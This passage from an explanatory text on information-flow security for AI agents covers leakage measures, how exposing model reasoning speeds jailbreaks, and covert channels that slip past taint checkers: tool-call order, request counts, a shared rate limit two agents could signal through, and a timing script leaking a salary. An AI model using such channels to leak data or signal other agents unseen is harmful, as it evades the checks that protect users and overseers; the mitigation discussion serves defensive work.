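where *I* is the information that the attacker gets from each reply about the target. In experiments with seven models and three types of attack, the number of queries needed was close to this prediction. Showing the attacker the model's reasoning, or the scores behind its choice of words, increased the leak by about half a bit per query. That was enough to cut the median number of queries for a jailbreak, which gets a model to ignore its safety rules, from thousands to tens.

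*SNEAK* (2026) uses a measure closer to Smith's vulnerability. One model writes a message about a secret word, and a second model reads it and estimates how likely each word on a list is to be the secret. The leakage is the probability that the second model assigns to the right word. The measure is useful for comparing models, but it isn't an upper limit on the leak, because a better guesser might learn more from the same message.

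### The order of calls, resources and timing

FIDES's guarantee leaves out the order of tool calls, which can carry a lot of information. If an agent with 16 tools makes ten calls that an observer can see, there are 16¹⁰ possible sequences, which can carry up to 40 bits, more than enough to encode a salary. Noninterference covers the order of calls if the calls are defined as public outputs.

The number of calls can leak information too. Tallam and Miller give the example of a loop that requests the same web page n times, where n is secret. None of the requests contains anything secret, but the website's access log shows how many there were. A checker that uses a program-counter label will reject this loop if web requests are on its list of sinks with a ceiling of {}. A tracker that follows only explicit flows will accept it. They suggest capping the number of repetitions or combining the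 calls into one request.

Agents can also signal through a shared resource, as in Lampson's example of a slowed machine. Suppose two agents share an hourly limit on model calls. One could use up the allowance to signal a 1 or leave some to signal a 0, and the other could read the bit by trying to make a call. If the policy permits all the calls, a taint checker reports nothing.

Most of the proofs also leave out timing. Consider this script:

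```
wait(salary / 1000)    # in seconds
post(benefits_site, "done")
```

An ordinary taint checker accepts the script because the message is a constant and no branch depends on the salary. If Ann earns 120,000, the message arrives after two minutes, and anyone who knows when the script started can work out her salary. Costa and colleagues exclude timing from their model, along with the length of network packets, which can reveal something about even an encrypted message.

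Timing attacks work in practice. Tallam and Miller cite 1996 research that recovered encryption keys from timing differences of less than a millisecond. *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* predicts that covert channels will become more attractive to attackers as developers get better at closing other channels.

Tallam and Miller recommend keeping precise clocks away from untrusted code, adding random delays, and making sensitive operations always take as long as their slowest case. Random delays make each timing measurement less reliable, but an attacker can often average them out over many runs. Matching the slowest case slows agents considerably, because some model calls take much longer than others.

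They also suggest handling tool calls on a fixed schedule, which makes it possible to calculate an upper limit on the leak. If a system sends messages only on the hour and every task finishes within eight hours, a message can arrive at one of eight times, so its arrival time can reveal at most 3 bits.
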